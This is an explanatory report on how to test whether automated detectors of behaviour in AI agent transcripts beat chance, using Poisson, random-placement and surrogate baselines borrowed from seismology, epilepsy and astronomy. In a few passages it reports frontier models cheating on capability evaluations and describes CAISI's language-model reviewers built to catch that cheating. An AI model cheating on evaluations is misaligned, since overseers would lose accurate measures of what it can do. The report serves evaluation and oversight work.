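# Testing whether automated behaviour detectors beat chance on AI transcripts

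## What it means for a detector to beat chance

Organisations that test AI systems increasingly use software to search the records of what those systems did. The software marks places where a system seems to have done something of interest, such as refusing a task, making an error or cheating. Some of these marks will be correct by luck. To find out whether the software works, an evaluator has to compare its score with the score that uninformed marking would get. Researchers define uninformed marking in several ways, and their definitions can lead to different conclusions about whether the same software works.

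### Transcripts, events and detectors

A transcript is the ordered record of one run of an AI system. Many of these systems are agents, which use tools in a loop to pursue a goal. An agent's transcript contains the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and their output. The record is divided into steps, and the analyst chooses what counts as a step. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counted messages in a 2025 study. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) number the model's outputs as turns in *Transect*, a software package for analysing long runs. Both schemes record the order of steps but not their timing, so neighbouring steps may be a second or an hour apart.

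An event is a step at which the behaviour of interest occurs, according to reference labels that usually come from human readers. A detector is any automated method that marks steps or whole transcripts, and a flag is a step it marks. Evaluators often call detectors "scanners", as in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from UK AISI, its American counterpart and several other groups.

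Evaluators need detectors because nobody can read every transcript. UK AISI's study ran nine models ten times on each of 71 cybersecurity tasks, which produced 6,390 transcripts, most of them 100 to 800 messages long. In about 30% of one model's transcripts, nearly every message from the model was some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". Judged by pass rate alone, these refusals would have looked like inability. Runs have grown since then. The single research project that Pilditch and colleagues analysed contained 580 outputs from the main agent, 79 deployments of sub-agents and almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments that models produce). Reading a small sample is a poor substitute when the behaviour is rare. Cheating may be rare in any one set of runs, but UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports it in every one of the institute's capability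 evaluations.

The simplest detectors search for words. Dubois and colleagues built one that looked for refusals by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found that it missed refusals worded differently. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a more elaborate detector to look for cheating, described in its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three language models each receive the transcript, a list of known ways to cheat on that set of tasks, and information about the intended solution. Each returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reports detections whose average confidence is at least 5.

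### The right transcript and the right step

A detector may report whether a transcript contains a behaviour or where in the transcript the behaviour occurs. Dubois and colleagues give an example of each. Their language-model refusal detector assigns one label to a whole transcript, while a pattern-matching detector lists every message in which the computer replied "command not found". CAISI's system does some of both, since its reviewer models point to particular messages but the final score applies to the whole transcript.

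A detector that can tell which runs failed may not be able to find the step where they failed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied agents that failed without any error message. Its detector measured how far a model's internal activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs, were from those in successful runs. On retail customer-service tasks, this distance separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.794. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5.) But the step with the largest distance matched the labelled failure step in only 12% of failed retail runs. Part of the gap comes from the labels, which for most of these failures mark where the agent gave up rather than a verified mistake.

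For whole transcripts, chance has a fairly settled meaning. Each transcript is a separate run, so an analyst can shuffle the detector's verdicts among the runs and see how well the shuffled verdicts do. Chance is harder to define when a detector marks individual steps, because the steps of one transcript follow from one another, and an error at one step may provoke another at the next. Shuffling verdicts among steps assumes that order does not matter, which someone may dispute. The report therefore deals mainly with step marking from here on.

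### How evaluators validate detectors now

Current advice is mostly about comparing detectors with people. Dubois and colleagues recommend running the detector, obtaining reference labels for a sample of its results and computing how well the labels agree with the detector. The sample should be stratified, meaning that the evaluator deliberately draws from every category of result. It should include transcripts that the detector left unmarked, because otherwise the evaluator will not see what the detector missed. Ideally the human raters do not see the detector's output. Where the behaviour is a matter of judgement, as with harmfulness or tone, Dubois and colleagues recommend using several raters and measuring how far they agree with each other.

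The usual scores are precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the detector's marks that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it marks. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are high. In the guide's worked example, a refusal detector reached an F1 of 0.998 on 400 samples.

For the work before that final check, CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests starting with "overzealous" reviewer models, because evaluators can reduce false alarms later but may never learn of cases the detector missed. It also recommends checking flagged cases by hand and saving the human labels to validate later versions of the detector. CAISI also combines several reviewer models. Disagreements between them point to unclear rules in the instructions, and pooling their scores reduces the effect of an occasional mistake by one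 model.

In practice, researchers fall somewhat short of this advice. UK AISI only spot-checked its detectors in the 2025 study, and its researchers wrote that statistical validation would have been better. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) were more thorough in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, for which they built detectors for four kinds of flaw in the standard task sets that evaluators use. They aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each task set, then reweighted the results to correct for oversampling flagged ones. However, their human graders could see the detectors' output, which may have biased the grades towards it. Mohl and colleagues also wrote that a usable estimate of recall needs roughly 100 confirmed cases. If one transcript in ten contains the flaw, someone has to read about 1,000 transcripts to find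 that many.

These results don't include the score an uninformed detector would have achieved. That omission hardly matters for an F1 of 0.998, but it matters a good deal for Mohl and colleagues' detectors, which scored between 0.14 and 0.74, because F1 has no fixed chance level. If half of all transcripts contain the behaviour, a detector that flags every transcript has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. If one in twenty contains it, the same detector has an F1 of about 0.10.

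### Why a hit count misleads

The obvious score for a detector that flags steps is the hit count, the number of events that at least one flag catches. A detector may flag the message in which an agent announces a shortcut, while the human reader labels the command that carries it out. Analysts therefore usually count a flag as catching an event if it falls within a set number of steps of that event, called the tolerance window.

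The hit count alone does not distinguish a good detector from a worthless one, because a detector that flags every step catches every event. With a tolerance of one step, flagging every third step is enough. In a transcript of 200 steps, 67 flags at steps 2, 5, 8 and so on up to 200 catch every event, wherever the events lie.

Precision exposes tricks of this sort, but precision alone doesn't show whether a detector beats chance. Suppose that one step in 200 is an event and that a detector's flags are right one time in ten. Nine in ten of its flags are false alarms, but it is still twenty times more precise than random flagging, which would be right one time in 200. Precision, like F1, is hard to interpret without knowing what random flagging would score.

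Some published work reports raw counts of this kind. Pilditch and colleagues counted how often the agent in their research project began a new phase of work soon after a message from its human operator. A new phase began within three steps of 18 of the 57 messages. Widening the window to ten steps raised the count to 28, with no change in the agent's behaviour. They present these figures as co-occurrence counts and draw no causal conclusion. That caution seems right, because the run had 129 phases in 580 turns under one of their labelling schemes. A new phase therefore began every four or five turns on average, and a fair number of messages would have had one close by whatever the operator wrote.

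In a small example, a transcript has 200 steps. Human readers have labelled ten of them as events, and a detector has flagged twelve. A flag catches any event within one step of it, so a flag at step 61 would catch an event at step 60, 61 or 62. The detector catches five of the ten events.

The detector caught five of the ten instances of the behaviour, so its recall is 50%. It flagged only 12 of the 200 steps, so it didn't reach that recall by flagging everything. But some of the five catches could be luck, and we can't tell how many from the hit count.

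### Turning the question into a test

Statisticians use a significance test for such questions. The null hypothesis is the explanation the analyst tries to rule out, here that the flags carry no information about where the events are. The test statistic is the number the analyst computes from the data to judge that explanation, here the hit count of five. The p-value is the probability of getting a test statistic at least that high if the null hypothesis is true.

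To calculate the p-value, the analyst needs a null baseline, which is the distribution of hit counts expected from flags that carry no information. The analyst can simulate this distribution. If the detector scored five hits and 40 out of 1,000 simulated hit counts were five or more, the p-value would be about 0.04, and the analyst would reject the null hypothesis at the conventional 0.05 threshold. A p-value of 0.04 does not mean that the detector has a 4% probability of being useless, and it does not measure how good the detector is.

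The simulated hit counts depend on how the analyst defines chance, so the same five catches out of ten could look impressive or ordinary. The simplest method scatters the events or the flags independently and uniformly over the 200 steps. This is close to assuming a Poisson process, in which events occur independently and at a constant average rate. But real events and flags may come in bunches, so some analysts prefer surrogates, which are artificial series that keep the bunching but break any link between flags and events. Others consider random flags too weak a baseline in any form, and compare the detector with a simple rule, such as flagging the step after every visible error. Still others build a random detector and score its flags exactly as they score the real one's, with the same tolerance window, so that any generosity in the scoring benefits both.

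No published study seems to have tested an AI transcript detector against a Poisson or random-placement null with a tolerance window. Naagarajan and Streif come closest, with a baseline that picks one step of a failed run at random. It is right with probability 1/*n* in a run of *n* steps, or 0.5% of the time in a run of 200. That case has one labelled step, one guess and no tolerance window, so it is much simpler than one with ten events and twelve flags. Dubois and colleagues mention random baselines, but as a way to interpret a finding about the AI system, such as its refusal rate, and not to validate the detector. *Form Without Function* (2026) tested and rejected the hypothesis that AI agents' posts on the social network Moltbook followed a Poisson process, but it did not involve a detector.

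The methods come mainly from fields that faced the same problem earlier. Seismologists have long asked whether earthquake alarms succeed more often than they would by chance, and epilepsy researchers ask the same about seizure warnings. Climate scientists often ask whether two kinds of extreme event, such as floods and disease outbreaks, coincide more often than they would if they were unrelated.

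## The case for placing events at random

The simplest uninformed detector places its flags at random. An analyst can calculate how it would score from the length of the transcript, the number of events, the number of flags and the width of the tolerance window, without building the detector or looking at the transcript again. Researchers who use this comparison have worked out a formula for the score, when it holds, and what to do when it doesn't.

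### The Poisson process

In a Poisson process, the standard mathematical model of random events, the average rate is constant and one event does not change the chance of another. If a 200-step transcript has ten events, the rate is one per 20 steps. In the step-by-step version of the model, each step then has a 5% chance of being an event, regardless of what happened before. The chance that the next event comes within five steps is about 23%, whether the last event just happened or was 50 steps ago.

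In a continuous-time Poisson process, the gaps between events follow an exponential distribution. If events occur at rate λ, a gap lasts longer than *t* with probability e^(−λ*t*), so short gaps are more common than long ones. Some events will fall close together by chance, and two errors three steps apart are therefore not enough to show clustering.

Analysts usually fix the number of random events at the number they observed. The Poisson model then becomes the random-placement null, which places each event on the timeline independently, with every position equally likely.

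### From one flag to a hit count

Donges, Schleussner and colleagues (2016) derived the formula for the number of hits in *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series*. To find out whether floods set off epidemics, they counted how many epidemics had at least one flood within a set time before them. An evaluator can replace the epidemics with real events and the floods with flags. The share of events with a flag nearby is then the detector's recall, and the share of flags with an event nearby is its precision.

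Suppose that the record has length *T* and that a flag catches an event if it lands in a window of length *w* around it. A single flag, dropped at random, lands in the window of a given event with probability

*p* = *w*/*T*.

(Donges and colleagues also allow for a fixed delay between the two series, which they subtract from *T*.)

The flag misses that window with probability 1 − *p*. If there are *N* flags and each lands independently of the others, they all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. At least one of them therefore catches the event with probability

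*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Each of the *M* events has this same chance *q*. If catching one event has no bearing on catching another, the hit count behaves like the number of heads in *M* tosses of a biased coin. It follows the binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly *K* hits is

P(*K*) = C(*M*, *K*) qᴷ (1 − q)ᴹ⁻ᴷ,

where C(*M*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* events out of *M*. The expected number of hits is *Mq*, and the standard deviation is the square root of *Mq*(1 − *q*). To get the p-value, the analyst adds up P(*K*) from the observed hit count to *M*.

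In the 200-step example, a detector placed 12 flags and caught five of ten events, with a tolerance of one step either side. The window is three steps wide, so a single random flag catches a given event with probability *p* = 3/200 = 0.015. The chance that at least one of 12 random flags catches it is 1 − 0.985¹², or about 0.166. Random flags would catch 1.66 of the ten events on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.2, and the probability of their catching five or more is 0.015. An evaluator using the conventional threshold of 0.05 would conclude that the detector did better than chance. Four hits would not have been enough, because random flags catch four or more about 7% of the time.

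The calculation for precision is the same with the two series swapped. The probability that a random flag falls within a step of at least one of the ten events is 1 − 0.985¹⁰, or about 0.14. A detector whose flags were right 14% of the time on this transcript would do no better than random flagging.

An analyst can measure how much better than chance a detector is by dividing the number of hits by the number expected by chance, which here gives 5/1.66, or about three. *A framework for detection and classification of events in neural activity*, by Bokil, Pesaran and colleagues, reports this kind of ratio for a program that predicted monkeys' eye movements from brain recordings. A prediction counted as correct if it fell within a quarter of a second of the movement. The program caught between 4.5 and 6.5 times as many movements as randomly placed predictions would have, depending on the type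 of recording.

### Why analysts choose it

A paper can give all four numbers in one sentence, and readers can then redo the calculation without the transcripts, labels or code. Chance is also clearly defined, because the random detector uses no information except the number of flags it may place. Naagarajan and Streif's random-step baseline is the same calculation with one flag and a window of one step.

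Random placement also leaves the analyst little to tune. To make artificial flags that cluster like the real ones, an analyst must decide how to measure the clustering and how to reproduce it. Different decisions give different p-values, and the analyst may choose, perhaps unintentionally, the one that favours the detector. Random placement avoids both decisions. It still requires a tolerance window, but so does any other method that scores flags with a tolerance.

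Random placement also works with very little data, which is why Donges and colleagues used it. Their database held 3,468 floods and 1,152 epidemics from 1950 to 2009, but they could only match floods with epidemics in the same country, and some countries had very few of either. They had too few events to estimate the typical gaps between them, which they would have needed for a null baseline that preserved those gaps. Instead, they scattered each country's floods and epidemics at random over the 60 years and repeated this 1,000 times. About 20% of the real epidemics had followed a flood within a month. About 7% of the real floods had preceded an epidemic by a month or less, a rate that was significant at the 99% level. Transcripts can be just as sparse. Ten labelled events provide only nine gaps from which to estimate a distribution.

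The formula gives a probability directly, so an evaluator can also use it before running the detector to see whether a test is worth doing. On the 200-step transcript with 12 flags, the detector must catch five of the ten events for the result to be significant. If the transcript had only two events, the detector would have to catch both, which random flags would do about 3% of the time. If it had only one, no result could be significant, because random flags would catch that event 17% of the time.

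Seismologists object that random alarms are too easy to beat when events are known to cluster. That is a reason to distrust the result when a detector passes, but a failure is still informative. If a detector catches no more events than randomly placed flags would, an evaluator has little reason to run a harder comparison.

### When the formula breaks down

Donges and colleagues give the formula on the condition that both series contain many events and the window is short compared with the average gap between events. In the 200-step example, the average gap is 20 steps and the window is three steps, which is reasonably short. But ten events and 12 flags are not many, so the answer of 0.015 is an approximation.

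The condition on the window is needed because overlapping windows share flags. If events fall at steps 60 and 61, a flag at either step catches both. The two catches are then not independent, so the binomial distribution is wrong.

Donges and colleagues checked the formula against simulations. They put ten random events in one series, varied the number of events in the other series and the width of the window, and ran 1,000 simulations for each combination. The formula was accurate only when the number of events in the second series was much greater than one and much smaller than *T*/*w*, the number of windows that would fit end to end in the record (about 67 in the 200-step example). Otherwise, it tended to overestimate both the expected hit rate and its spread, probably in part because windows near the ends of a record extend past the data, where no events can occur. Overestimating usually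 makes the test harder to pass, so it is more likely to make a good detector fail than to let a useless one pass.

When the formula's conditions do not hold, the analyst can simulate the null baseline by repeatedly placing the same numbers of events and flags at random. In *CoinCalc*, Siegmund, Siegmund and Donner (2016) provide free software for both the formula and the simulation, which they call a shuffle test. They warn that a low p-value from the formula can mean either that the two series are related or that the approximation has failed. The shuffle test rules out the second explanation when the only problem is that events are too common. It takes almost no computing time on a transcript of a few hundred steps, so there is little reason to rely on the formula alone.

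### The random predictor in epilepsy research

Epilepsy researchers have probably argued about chance baselines as much as anyone. They want devices that monitor a patient's brain activity and warn of a coming seizure. Each warning covers a period of time, so a device that gives enough warnings will catch most seizures even if it cannot predict them.

Schelter, Winterhalder and colleagues (2006), in *Testing statistical significance of multivariate time series analysis techniques*, compared seizure-prediction methods with a random predictor. The random predictor ignores the brain recording and raises alarms as a Poisson process, at the false-alarm rate allowed for the real method. If that rate is 0.15 an hour and a seizure has to start within a particular ten-minute period to count as predicted, the random predictor predicts any one seizure with probability 1 − e^(−0.025), or about 2.5%.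 The number of seizures it predicts is then binomial, as in the derivation above. Schelter and colleagues use a much higher probability to show how misleading a few successes can be. If the random predictor had a 50% chance of predicting each seizure, it would predict at least one of five seizures 97% of the time, but all five only 3% of the time.

They also corrected for trying many signals and reporting the best. Their method compared pairs of electrodes, and six electrodes make 15 pairs. If one uninformative signal reaches a given score with probability *P*, at least one of *d* independent uninformative signals reaches it with probability 1 − (1 − *P*)ᵈ. The same correction applies to an evaluator who writes 15 detectors and reports the one that scored five hits on the 200-step transcript. If the detectors were independent, the p-value would rise from 0.015 to about 0.20, and even four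 detectors would raise it above 0.05. Detectors that are variations on one prompt probably make many of the same mistakes, so their corrected p-value would lie somewhere between 0.015 and 0.20.

Schelter and colleagues tested their method on four patients with five seizures each. It clearly beat the random predictor in two patients. In a third, it predicted 60% of seizures at some settings, but the score needed to beat chance at those settings was also as high as 60%. They calculated that with five seizures and more than 44 electrodes, even a perfect score could not have been significant.

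Later studies often match the random predictor to the time a patient spends under warning instead of the number of false alarms. If a warning light is on 30% of the time, at moments unrelated to seizures, about 30% of seizures will begin while it is on. The random predictor's sensitivity (the epilepsy term for recall) therefore equals the share of time under warning. Gadhoumi, Gotman and Lina (2015) used this rule in *Scale Invariance Properties of Intracerebral EEG Improve Seizure Prediction*. Their system's warnings were on 25.1% of the time and predicted 80.5% of seizures, and the system beat chance in up to 13 of 17 patients.

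The rule needs adjusting if a seizure counts as predicted only when it comes some minutes after the alarm, so that the patient has time to act. Ozdemir and Yildirim (2014), in *Patient Specific Seizure Prediction System Using Hilbert Spectrum and Bayesian Networks Classifiers*, used a formula that allows for this delay. If ρ is the share of time under warning, λ the rate of random alarms and *d* the delay, the formula simplifies to

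chance sensitivity = 1 − (1 − ρ) × exp(1 − e^(−λ*d*)).

With no delay the exponential factor equals one, which leaves ρ, the share of time under warning. With a delay, chance sensitivity is lower.

Ozdemir and Yildirim's system predicted 84 of 87 seizures in 21 patients and spent 13.9% of the time under warning on average. It beat chance in all but one patient. In that patient it predicted three of four seizures, but it was under warning 53% of the time. With the study's five-minute delay, a random predictor would have had about a 49% chance of predicting each seizure and a 29% chance of predicting at least three of the four. The system also predicted three of four seizures in another patient, with no false alarms in 23 hours of recording.

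For the patient without false alarms, the published p-value is zero. That is too good to be true, because 23 hours without a false alarm do not prove that the system never raises one. The calculation treats the observed rate as the true rate, and a random predictor with a rate of zero never gives a warning at all. Essick, Mo and Katsavounidis (2020), in *A Coincidence Null-Test for Poisson-Distributed Events*, deal with this problem in a test for gravitational-wave detectors. They average over all the rates that could have produced the observed count. If a sensor recorded *N* events in a period *T*, the probability that one lies within a time τ of a randomly chosen moment is

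1 − (1 + 2τ/*T*)⁻⁽ᴺ⁺¹⁾,

which stays above zero even when *N* is zero. For a large *N* the correction makes almost no difference. It would matter for a detector that flags only one or two steps in a long transcript.

The share-of-time rule carries over easily to transcripts, where a flag normally counts from the step it marks. Twelve flags with a tolerance of one step cover 36 of 200 steps, or 18% of the transcript, if their windows don't overlap. If the ten events were scattered at random, five or more would fall in the covered part with probability 0.021. This is slightly higher than the 0.015 for randomly placed flags, which sometimes overlap and so cover only 16.6% of the transcript on average. An evaluator who has the flags can count the covered steps instead of estimating them.

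Testing a method on many patients creates a further problem, because the method will pass in some of them by luck. Alvarado-Rojas, Valderrama and colleagues (2014), in *Slow modulations of high-frequency activity (40–140 Hz) discriminate preictal changes*, tested a method on 53 patients with 558 seizures, and it beat the random predictor in seven patients. At a threshold of 0.05, luck alone would produce two or three passes on average. Alvarado-Rojas and colleagues put the probability of seven or more passes by luck at 1.6%, so the method probably works for some patients, although it showed nothing for most. An evaluator who tests a detector on each of 53 transcripts could likewise calculate the probability of getting at least the observed number of passes by luck.

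### Steps instead of continuous time

A Poisson process runs in continuous time, where events have no duration and two events never coincide. A transcript is a list of steps, so the calculation needs two changes.

The simpler change is to the length of the window. In continuous time, a tolerance of one unit on either side makes a window two units long. In a transcript, a tolerance of one step on either side makes a window of three steps, because the middle step counts too. Siegmund and colleagues explain that a tolerance of *k* steps makes a window of 2*k* + 1 steps, or *k* + 1 if flags count on one side only. Leaving out the middle step is an easy mistake to make, and it can be serious when the tolerance is small. In the 200-step example, using a window of two steps instead of three gives a probability of 0.003 for five or more hits, about a fifth of the correct value.

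The other change is to rule out repeated flags. The formula places each flag independently, so two can land on the same step, which would happen in more than a quarter of random placements of 12 flags on 200 steps. A real detector marks each step at most once, so the analyst draws 12 different steps at random. The probability that all 12 miss the three steps around a given event is (188 × 187 × 186)/(200 × 199 × 198), or 0.830, so the chance of catching the event is 0.170 instead of 0.166.

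The p-value also depends on whether the analyst places the events at random along with the flags, though the detector passes at the 0.05 threshold either way. If both are placed at random, the probability of five or more hits stays close to 0.015. If the events stay where they are, and their windows do not overlap or run past the ends of the transcript, the probability falls to about 0.010. Each flag can then catch at most one event, so every hit leaves fewer flags to catch the other events, and high hit counts are rarer than the binomial distribution implies.

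Drawing without replacement makes more difference when a detector flags a large part of the transcript. With 60 flags on 200 steps, the formula puts a random detector's chance of catching each event at 60%, but the true chance is 66%. This error makes the detector being tested look better against chance than it is, whereas the error that Donges and colleagues found in their simulations usually makes it look worse. An evaluator whose detector flags too many steps should therefore draw steps without replacement instead of using the formula.

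Chance precision is also higher when events are dense. Salvi (2006), in *Segment Boundary Detection via Class Entropy Measurements in Connectionist Phoneme Recognition*, tested software that finds the boundaries between speech sounds in a recording divided into 10-millisecond steps. About 11.4% of the possible positions were real boundaries, so a random guess was within one step of a boundary about 34% of the time (3 × 11.4%) and within two steps 57% of the time. Salvi confirmed the calculation by drawing random positions without repetition. These percentages are the precision expected by chance, however many guesses the software makes. They would be about the same for a detector of something that happens at every ninth step of a transcript, so a precision of 57% with a tolerance of two steps would be no better than guessing.

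### What the method assumes about events and flags

An evaluator who uses a random-placement null assumes that the events occur independently and at a constant rate, that the flags do too, and that the two series are unrelated. The evaluator wants to test only the last assumption.

If flags land at random, they catch 1.66 of the ten events on average no matter how the events are arranged, apart from small effects at the ends of the transcript. The p-value does depend on the arrangement. When events are bunched together, flags tend to catch several at once or none, so high hit counts become more common even though the average is the same.

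A changing rate causes a different problem. Donges and colleagues found that more than half of epidemics followed a flood within 12 months, which was more than random placement would produce. But in tropical countries both floods and epidemics are concentrated in the rainy season. As they point out, their test could therefore have matched floods with unrelated epidemics in the next year's rainy season. The same could happen in a transcript if an agent makes more errors late in a run and the detector also flags more steps there. The flags would then beat random placement even if the detector could not tell an error from any other late step.

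Essick and colleagues make similar assumptions about their sensors. They accept that many practical applications violate these assumptions, but defend them as "generally good local approximations" and as a starting point for more general analyses. That defence is reasonable over short stretches in which the rate hardly changes. Over a whole transcript, a low p-value is evidence against the three assumptions taken together. An evaluator can attribute it to the detector only if there are separate reasons to think that the events and the flags are each scattered at random.

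## The case for random baselines that keep the clustering

Evaluators rarely have reason to assume that events or flags in a transcript are independent. An agent that meets an error may retry the same command and get the same error, and a detector that flags one message about a shortcut will probably flag the follow-up message too. If the detector's flags match events better than randomly placed flags do, the detector may be tracking the events, or the result may only reflect this clustering. Researchers use surrogates, which are random baselines that keep the clustering, to rule out the second explanation.

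Suppose the ten events in a 200-step transcript form a single burst at steps 101 to 110, and the detector flags steps 93 to 104. With a tolerance of one step, it catches the events at steps 101 to 105. The binomial formula gives a probability of 0.015 for five or more hits, wherever the flags and events lie. But all five hits come from one burst of flags overlapping one burst of events. *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information* describes the same problem in brain recordings: if two peaks coincide by luck, many of the points around them do too.

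To allow for this, an analyst can slide the whole block of flags along the transcript and count the positions where it catches at least as many events as it did in its actual position. If flags that run past the end wrap around to the start, the block has 200 possible positions. It catches at least five events in 15 of them, including the actual one, so the p-value is 15/200, or 0.075, and the detector fails at the 0.05 threshold. It would have passed if it had caught all ten events, because only five positions achieve that.

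Haiminen, Mannila and Terzi (2008), in *Determining significance of pairwise co-occurrences of events in bursty sequences*, tried both kinds of random baseline on artificial sequences in which the events were bursty but unrelated. Their tests found a relation between two chosen types of event in at least 85 out of 100 trials when the baseline placed events uniformly at random, and in at most one when it kept the bursts.

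### How to make surrogates

In a circular shift, the analyst picks a number *k* between 1 and *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of steps in the transcript, and moves every flag *k* steps later. In a 200-step transcript with *k* = 50, a flag at step 100 moves to step 150 and a flag at step 180 wraps round to step 30. The analyst then counts hits against the real events, which stay where they are, and repeats this for other values of *k*. A circular shift keeps the number of flags and every gap between them, except where the end of the transcript joins the start. It breaks the alignment between flags and events, but it also changes where the flags fall relative to the start and end of the run.

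For gap shuffling, the analyst lists the gaps between successive flags, puts them in random order and lays the flags out again from a random starting point. The shuffle keeps the number of flags and the set of gaps, but not the order of the gaps. For example, flags at steps 10, 11, 12, 60, 61 and 62 have gaps of 1, 1, 48, 1 and 1. If the new order is 1, 48, 1, 1 and 1, the two groups of three become a pair and a group of four. *SPIKY* (2014), a program for comparing the firing times of nerve cells, offers gap shuffling as one of four kinds of surrogate, each keeping a different property of the data.

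Shuffling blocks of steps preserves larger patterns. The analyst cuts a 200-step transcript into, say, ten blocks of 20 steps, leaves the flags in place within each block and shuffles the blocks. Bursts of flags stay intact unless they straddle a cut. The analyst has to choose the block length, and longer blocks keep more of the structure but allow fewer arrangements. The block bootstrap is a related method in which the analyst draws blocks with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and the number of flags varies.

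An analyst can also shuffle flags only within stretches of similar activity, such as reading files, writing code or running tests. Each flag moves to a random step in its own stretch. The number of flags in each stretch stays the same, so if the detector flags more steps during testing, the shuffled flags are also more frequent there. Any bunching within a stretch disappears. *Conditional Modeling and the Jitter Method of Spike Re-sampling* (2011) applies this method to nerve-cell recordings, with 20-millisecond windows as the stretches. It also describes a variant, pattern jitter, that preserves short patterns.

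The stretches have to be much longer than the tolerance window, or a moved flag will often match the same event as before. The research run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed would be a poor candidate because its phases were so short.

The last method needs several transcripts of the same task. The analyst scores the flags from one transcript against the events from another. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* uses a version of this method called session permutation. It adds up the correlation between brain activity and behaviour over all recording sessions, then randomly re-pairs the sessions 1,000 times and recalculates the total each time. Re-pairing keeps each series whole, including its opening, and removes only the link between the two recordings from the same session.

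When human readers have labelled several behaviours in a transcript, the analyst can also keep the labelled steps where they are and shuffle the labels among them, an idea suggested by Haiminen and colleagues' nulls. An error detector would then have to catch more errors than it would with shuffled labels, so it would get no credit for merely flagging eventful parts of the run.

### From surrogates to a p-value

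All these methods produce a set of surrogate scores, which the analyst converts into a p-value:

*p* = (1 + number of surrogates scoring at least as high as the real flags)/(1 + number of surrogates).

The 1s added to the numerator and denominator count the real series as one of the arrangements. If the flags carry no information, the real series is as likely to rank first as any other. In the burst example, 14 of the 199 shifted series caught five or more events, so the p-value is (1 + 14)/(1 + 199), or 0.075 as before. Without the added 1s, a detector that beat every surrogate would have a p-value of zero, which no finite number of surrogates can justify.

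Lai and Unwin (2026), in *An All-Sky Search for Moving Gamma-Ray Sources with Fermi-LAT*, used this formula in astronomy. Fermi-LAT is an orbiting telescope that records the direction, energy and arrival time of gamma-ray photons. They looked for clusters of photons that shifted position from year to year, as those from a nearby moving source would, and found 577 candidate tracks. To estimate how many tracks would appear by chance, they made 60 randomised skies. Each photon kept its direction and energy but got a new arrival time, drawn from the times recorded in the same region of the sky. This kept crowded regions crowded but broke up the track of any real moving source.

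The randomised skies contained 533 tracks on average, and three of the 60 had at least 577. The p-value was therefore (1 + 3)/(1 + 60), or 0.066, so Lai and Unwin reported no significant excess.

They would probably have reached a different conclusion if they had assumed the number of tracks followed a Poisson distribution. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, but the variance of the randomised counts was 1.37 times their mean, probably because tracks can share photon clusters and so tend to appear together. A Poisson count with a mean of 533 reaches 577 only about 3% of the time, so the result would have been significant at the 0.05 threshold.

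The new arrival times also erased changes in the brightness of stationary sources, which Lai and Unwin would have liked to keep. A stationary source that brightens and fades can appear to shift position and look like a slow-moving one, and the randomised skies contained no false tracks of this kind. The real sky had 159 slow tracks against an average of 133 in the randomised skies, although the difference was not significant after a correction for running two checks. Lai and Unwin concluded that they could neither confirm nor exclude contamination. An evaluator faces the same risk with any surrogate that removes more than the link between flags and events.

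### Surrogate seizures

Epilepsy researchers often randomise the seizure times and keep the alarms unchanged. Batista, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *EEG epilepsy seizure prediction*, moved each seizure to a random time within its own seizure-free period, then checked whether their system's alarms predicted the real seizures better than the moved ones. Their best method did so in 62% of 37 patients, and a standard method did so in 49%. Pinto, Leal and colleagues (2021), in *A personalized and evolutionary algorithm for interpretable EEG epilepsy seizure prediction*, also moved seizure times at random, and their method predicted the real seizures better than the moved ones in 32% of 19 patients. *Ambulatory seizure forecasting with a wrist-worn device* describes a stricter procedure, in which the random seizure times preserved the number of seizures and the distribution of the intervals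 between them.

Surrogates may have made little difference in some of these studies. Batista and colleagues used only seizures at least 4.5 hours apart to avoid clusters, so there was little clustering left to preserve. The number of seizures was also small. Pinto, Coelho and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable EEG seizure prediction using a multiobjective evolutionary algorithm*, tested their system on 238 seizures in 93 patients, an average of about 2.6 each. Their comparison method predicted every seizure with an acceptable false-alarm rate in eight patients, but seven of the eight had only one test seizure.

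A single seizure cannot form a cluster, so moving it to a random time amounts to applying the random predictor's share-of-time rule. The same is true of a transcript with one event, unless the analyst restricts where the event can go.

### Short transcripts and few events

A transcript with *n* steps has only *n* circular shifts, counting the unshifted original, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/*n*. In a 200-step transcript the limit is 0.005, which is low enough for most purposes. In a 15-step transcript it is 0.067, so no detector could pass at the 0.05 threshold. Drawing 999 random shifts would not help, because they would only repeat the same 14 alternatives to the original.

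The smallest shifts are also of little use. After a shift of one step, many flags still catch the same events, so a good detector's surrogates score well and its p-value rises. *Tablet-Camera Iris Landmarks and EEG/PPG-Derived Arousal Indices During Naturalistic Reading* deals with a similar problem by leaving out the smallest shifts, which left its shorter series with 87 to 239 shifts each. Liang, Dyson and colleagues (2025) proved in *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* that shift tests control false positives under certain conditions, but they list as an open question whether the proof still holds when the analyst leaves out small shifts.

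Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, proposed a version without the wrap-around. The analyst sets aside *N* steps at each end of one series, compares the middle part with the matching part of the other series, and then slides the other series by up to *N* steps in either direction. This gives 2*N* + 1 positions. Harris proved that the probability of the real position coming first by chance is never more than 1/(*N* + 1), but can be almost twice the 1/(2*N* + 1) that would apply if every position were equally likely to come first.

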